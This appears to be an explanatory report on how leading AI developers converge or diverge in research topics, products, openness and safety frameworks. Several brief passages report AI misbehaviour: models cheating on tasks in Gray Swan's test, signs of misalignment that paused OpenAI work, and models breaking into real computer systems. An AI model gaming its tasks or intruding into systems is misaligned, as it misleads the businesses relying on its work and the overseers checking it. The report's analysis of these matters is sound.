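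*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2022) studied AI papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a site where researchers share work before peer review. A program grouped words that often occur together in the papers' abstracts into topics, such as recommendation systems or medical scans. The researchers then removed generic topics, leaving about 560.

They measured diversity in three ways. Balance depends on how evenly papers divide among the topics. The Weitzman measure adds up how different the topics are, regardless of how many papers each has. The Rao-Stirling index accounts for both the balance of papers and the differences between topics. In the invented example below, image recognition and translation are 0.2 apart because they use similar methods, and both are 0.9 away from symbolic logic, an older approach built on explicit rules.

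| Share of papers (images / translation / logic) | Balance | Weitzman | Rao-Stirling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% / 0% | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 50% / 0% / 50% | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 98% / 1% / 1% | 0.04 | 1.1 | 0.02 |

Balance here is the chance that two randomly chosen papers have different topics, and the Rao-Stirling index is the average distance between their topics. The field in the last row scores lowest on both, but highest on the Weitzman measure because it has at least one paper on every topic.

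Two measures of the diversity of AI research on arXiv, balance and the Rao-Stirling index, rose strongly after 2012 as researchers took up deep learning. This is the training of large neural networks, on which today's leading models rely. Both measures levelled off from 2017. The pattern mostly held with a different definition of AI, a different topic program and a sample with the same number of papers from each year. The evidence mainly shows that diversity stopped growing, so "narrowing" is a slightly strong word for it.

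Klinger and colleagues also drew repeated samples of 1,000 papers with and without a company author. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. They concentrated on language, images, advertising and the hardware for deep learning, while universities did more on health, law and ethics. This is some evidence that companies' research overlapped, because the pooled company papers would have looked varied if each company had specialised in something different. But the lower diversity could also be due to a few very active companies, such as Google and Microsoft, dominating the sample.

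The comparison of 188 individual organisations is much less convincing. The researchers estimated the difference between companies and other organisations in 18 ways. The paper marks all 18 estimates as at least weakly significant, but only five are statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Stanford, MIT and other elite American universities were among the narrowest organisations, alongside Google and Microsoft. Papers with a company author received about twice as many citations as the rest, even after adjusting for topic, so companies may have influenced what universities studied.

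Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, found the same gap in a later comparison of about 9,000 papers with public code in four fields of AI. University teams covered more topics than company teams in each field, and teams with members from both resembled company teams.

The evidence about the field as a whole is mixed. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) sorted 494,311 journal and conference papers into 150 topics and found that attention was spread more and more evenly across them until about 2012, then less and less evenly until the data end in 2021. That contradicts the arXiv result for the years just after 2012, perhaps because few AI researchers used arXiv before then. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that computer science papers grew steadily more alike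 between 2015 and 2025, though a little more slowly after 2021.

In *Paper Espresso*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion from 13,388 popular AI papers. Between May 2023 and April 2026, the papers remained about as diverse as if they were spread evenly across 240 topics. But the monthly number of papers more than tripled by its peak, and a larger sample usually contains more topics, so research could have narrowed somewhat even though measured diversity held steady.

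Methods also converged within at least one topic. By early 2025, about 65 per cent of the reinforcement-learning papers mentioned GRPO, the training method behind DeepSeek's R1. Researchers can therefore work on many different subjects and still adopt the same technique.

None of these studies compares the leading developers with one another, and none can separate the effects of rivalry from those of shared opportunity. Deep learning worked, and graphics chips designed for video games happened to suit it, so many researchers would have taken it up even without competition. Competition better explains why companies neglect research on health and ethics, which brings in less revenue.

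### Start-ups that reject the leading approach

Some well-funded start-ups are betting that the leading developers are pursuing the wrong line of research. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left the company in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that SSI has one goal and one product and doesn't compete for the top of leaderboards. Sutskever argues that developers spent 2020 to 2025 mainly making models larger, and that the next big advances need new ideas because models still generalise far worse than people.

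Investors valued SSI at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product or revenue. By late August 2026 it had raised $7 billion and still had nothing on sale, although Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close.

Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end. His start-up, AMI, builds world models, which learn to predict how a scene will change, for example when a robot pushes a cup. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts AMI's funding at $1.03 billion. It also reports that papers from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported the theory behind his method but found current models brittle.

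World Labs, which Fei-Fei Li and others founded in 2024 to build AI for the spatial and physical world, announced in September 2026 that it had agreed to join the chipmaker AMD (World Labs, 2026). The company said it needed more scale and a closer connection to hardware. Li's line of research will continue, but the start-up will no longer be independent if the deal closes as expected by the end of 2026.

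Founders' beliefs explain these choices best. Sutskever and LeCun could both have stayed with the approach that was already making money, but left because they disagreed about where it led. Acemoglu's theory predicts that such disagreement will sustain some neglected research lines.

The investors have a different motive. Amazon, a large investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI (Siegler, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, 2026), joined the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD in a €267 million funding round for Odyssey, another world-model start-up (The Irish Times, *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world*, 2026). Amazon can therefore profit whichever approach succeeds, and a chipmaker gains from any approach that needs a lot of chips. SSI's approach probably does, since the company arranged access to Nvidia's newest hardware in July (SiliconANGLE,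 *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*, 2026).

The world-model companies may not compete much with today's leaders, because robot control is largely a separate market. A language model from SSI would compete with them directly. The start-ups' funding is also small by the industry's standards. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, so AMI's entire funding was less than an average week of that revenue. These start-ups keep other lines of research going, but most of the industry's money still goes into large language models.

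### Customers and release strategies

The leading developers reach their customers in rather different ways.

| Developer | Main users or buyers | Release of models | Main channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Consumers, and increasingly businesses | Mostly closed | ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex, Microsoft's cloud |
| Anthropic | Businesses, especially for coding | Closed | Claude Code, sales by the token, other companies' clouds |
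| Google | Users of its search and office software, cloud customers | Closed Gemini, open-weight Gemma | Its own products and cloud |
| Meta | Users of its social apps | Closed Muse Wonder, open-weight Muse Spark Open | Its own apps, free downloads |
| DeepSeek | Businesses that want low prices, users of its free chatbot | Open-weight | Its own app and service, other companies that host its models |

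Developers' existing businesses explain many of these choices better than beliefs or regulation do. Google and Meta already had billions of users, while Anthropic had no consumer audience and sold to companies early. DeepSeek's open weights let foreign businesses run its models without sending data to China, which makes DeepSeek more acceptable to buyers who wouldn't trust its own service.

Developers' strategies have moved closer together, most obviously in coding. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. OpenAI followed with Codex CLI in April, Google with Gemini CLI in June and Alibaba with Qwen Code in July. All four let a programmer hand work to an agent from the command line, a text window for controlling a computer.

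The developers most likely all entered to compete for the same money, since businesses were clearly willing to pay for coding help. Coding also suits reinforcement learning, because a computer can check whether code passes its tests, and this made entry easier for all of them. Several could therefore have reached this product without watching Anthropic. Some rivals had probably started before the launch, as with Google's Deep Research.

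Developers have also moved towards one another on openness. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay arguing that open-source AI was the way forward. By October 2026 Meta's best model, Muse Wonder, was closed. OpenAI moved the other way in August 2025, when it released its first open-weight language models since 2019. Both companies now keep their strongest models closed and have released the weights of weaker ones. Competition probably explains this better than belief does, because Meta kept its best model closed once it had something valuable to sell, despite Zuckerberg's public support for openness.

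Meta may still struggle to sell Muse Wonder. It released Muse Spark Open three days later, and Patience expects that free model to be good enough for many of the buyers Meta needs. Meta also has no cloud business or sales force for large companies. Building these sales channels takes a developer much longer than copying a rival's release policy.

Google now sells access to a competitor's model. Its Gemini agent for workplaces chooses between Gemini and Claude for each job, based on quality and cost. Siegler reports that Microsoft and Amazon also want to direct customers to the right model, and seem comfortable letting others lead at the frontier. If this becomes the usual way to buy AI, distinct strengths will be worth more to a developer, because software can send each task to the model that does it best.

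Large customers can also affect what a developer builds. About a fifth of Anthropic's $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from two customers, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Patience cites. Anthropic has good reason to give those two what they want, even if most other buyers would prefer something else. But they can also demand that Anthropic match any improvement a rival offers them.

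### Safety rules that developers share

Most leading developers now publish a safety framework, which describes the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one.

Governments have since made some of this compulsory. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require the same of developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The deadline for reporting safety incidents is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises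 the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December.

Regulation best explains why these practices are now so common, but not how they began. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and their company wrote its safety framework more than two years before any state required one. Rivals then adopted the idea voluntarily, perhaps because they agreed with it or hoped to influence later laws.

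The rules have so far done more to make developers' paperwork alike than to make their models behave alike. Publishing a framework doesn't make developers equally careful, since California's law lets them choose many of their own thresholds and safeguards. The Accord's signatories include OpenAI and Google, whose models had the lowest and highest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test.

Developers sometimes hold back at the same time even when no law requires it. In August 2026 Siegler described an informal slowdown in which OpenAI and Anthropic had both delayed models. OpenAI had also paused some development while it investigated signs of misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. This slowdown fits the theories in which one firm's caution makes its rivals more cautious.

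The slowdown also fits several other explanations. Both companies had seen models break into real computer systems, and the White House was planning to vet frontier models before release. Siegler adds that the developers may have been short of computing power or trying to limit spending before selling shares to the public. The slowdown was brief at OpenAI, which had released GPT-6 Astra and its successor by the end of November.

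### Rules on which developers disagree

Microsoft and Anthropic have taken different positions on how people and models should treat each other. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. The code requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) notes that Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, so its effect on models is unknown.

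A month later, Anthropic announced a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards its models. The ban covers only extreme cases, and Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks AI systems aren't conscious. In TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026), he argues that models trained to think their welfare matters will become very hard to control.

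Leaders' beliefs explain this disagreement better than competition or regulation. No law requires either policy, and few customers are likely to choose a model because of a rule against tormenting it. Microsoft has a commercial reason to promise control, since it sells mainly to companies that worry about what an agent might do with their data. But Anthropic sells to the same kind of company and reached a different view about the model itself.

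### Whether safety sells

Some kinds of safety benefit the buyer directly. In Gray Swan's test, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 7.2 percentage points less often than Gemini 4 Neon. If each run with cheating costs a business $20 to fix, using Astra instead of Neon would save an average of $1.44 a run. Gray Swan designs its scenarios to encourage cheating, so the difference in ordinary work is probably smaller. Rivals therefore have an incentive to catch up on this kind of safety.

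Other safeguards mainly protect people who aren't customers. A company that uses a model to write invoices gains nothing when the model refuses to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguard may also block some of the company's own harmless requests. Developers can't expect ordinary buyers to pay much for such safeguards, so laws and founders' beliefs matter more here.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded by telling federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The same day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included similar limits. Claude then became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

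The refusal risked the loss of a large customer and seems to have attracted many small ones, though the publicity alone could have brought in some of them. Anthropic's lead among businesses is even weaker evidence that safety policies attract customers, because those businesses may have chosen Claude for its coding.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Under the safety frameworks of three leading developers, safeguards may depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 version lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to announce any such change and to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 version allowed weaker safeguards if a rival had already created a serious danger, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to it.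 Google DeepMind's February 2025 version says that the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

Competition explains these clauses. A developer that kept expensive safeguards while a reckless rival took its customers would lose money and might not make the world much safer. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them, as in Polborn's model. The human players in the AI race experiment did much the same when they copied a rival's unsafe choice.

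A promise can also reward a rival's good conduct. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did, and to help that project instead. The promise is hard to enforce because OpenAI would itself decide which rival qualified. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body that would test every developer's frontier models, and Siegler reports that other AI leaders have endorsed the idea. Such a body could show each developer whether its rivals were keeping to the same standard.
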